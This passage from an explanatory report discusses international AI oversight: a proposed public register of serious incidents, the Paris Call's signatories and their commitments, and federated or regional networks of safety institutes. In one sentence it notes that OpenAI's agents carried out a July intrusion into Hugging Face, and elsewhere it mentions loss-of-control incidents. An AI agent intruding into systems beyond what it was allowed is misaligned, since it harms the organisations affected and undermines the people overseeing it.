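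The scientists who wrote in October want the register of serious incidents to become public eventually. Countries in the lower tiers could then read it without anyone's permission, but a public entry would usually come too late to serve as a warning. The scientists concede that some incidents came from "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", according to *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, who did not sign, has argued that recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures, as Channel NewsAsia's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026) reports. Even if LeCun is right, developers could learn from one another's failures, so his argument would weaken the case for new controls more than the case for a register.

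The Paris Call came out of a meeting that President Emmanuel Macron chaired on 9 November. The signatories promised to build on the Network's work to create a common framework for evaluations, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). They also agreed to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and to strengthen early warnings about serious incidents, including cyberattacks and loss of control. Governments plan to set up confidential channels for whistleblowers, which could bring in reports that a company's management would prefer not to send.

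Haber's *Yapay zeka risklerine karşı ortak adım* (2026) lists the government signatories as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. All except France were also among the first to sign the Call for Control, so the two declarations largely reflect the same coalition. Hugging Face signed, as did OpenAI, whose agents were responsible for the July intrusion into Hugging Face. BetaKit reports that Google, Meta and the Chinese and American governments did not sign, and that nobody has explained how the signatories would enforce the commitments. In Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*, Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, agreed with the statement's content but said voluntary standards had not worked before.

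Britain took part in the Paris meeting without signing. Its prime minister offered the AI Security Institute's expertise and said that AI would be at the top of the agenda when the UK leads the G20 in 2027, according to *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026). The two governments that matter most, the US and China, are both G20 members and could discuss a duty to warn there, though having both involved would probably keep any agreement modest.

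### Institutes as nodes

Some advocates of closer cooperation don't want a central authority. The Atlantic Council article describes institutes as trusted "nodes" in a federated network, each independent but following common standards. It compares this with the internet, which no single authority controls. Institutes would report incidents in the same format and exchange methods and data directly. They could start now, without waiting for governments to agree on a new international body.

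This approach fits the distributed incident system that The Future Society proposed in May 2026, and it avoids the need to choose a host that every government trusts. But even on the internet, where data can take many routes, a few central organisations coordinate domain names and addresses so that no two computers claim the same one. A network of institutes would likewise need somebody to maintain the reporting format and the list of contact points, even if institutes sent every warning directly to each other.

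A network of nodes also leaves out countries that have no institute. The Atlantic Council article suggests regional networks and cites the Smart Africa AI Council as an example of cooperation already under way. Southeast Asian countries established an AI safety network during Malaysia's 2025 chairmanship of ASEAN. Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, warned at the New Delhi meeting that standards have little effect without an agency in each country that can enforce them.

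With regional networks, small countries would not each have to build a full testing institute, and the rest of the world would have fewer places to send a warning. But a regional office that received every warning for its members would be their hub, so they would need a second route for urgent messages, just as they would with a global hub.
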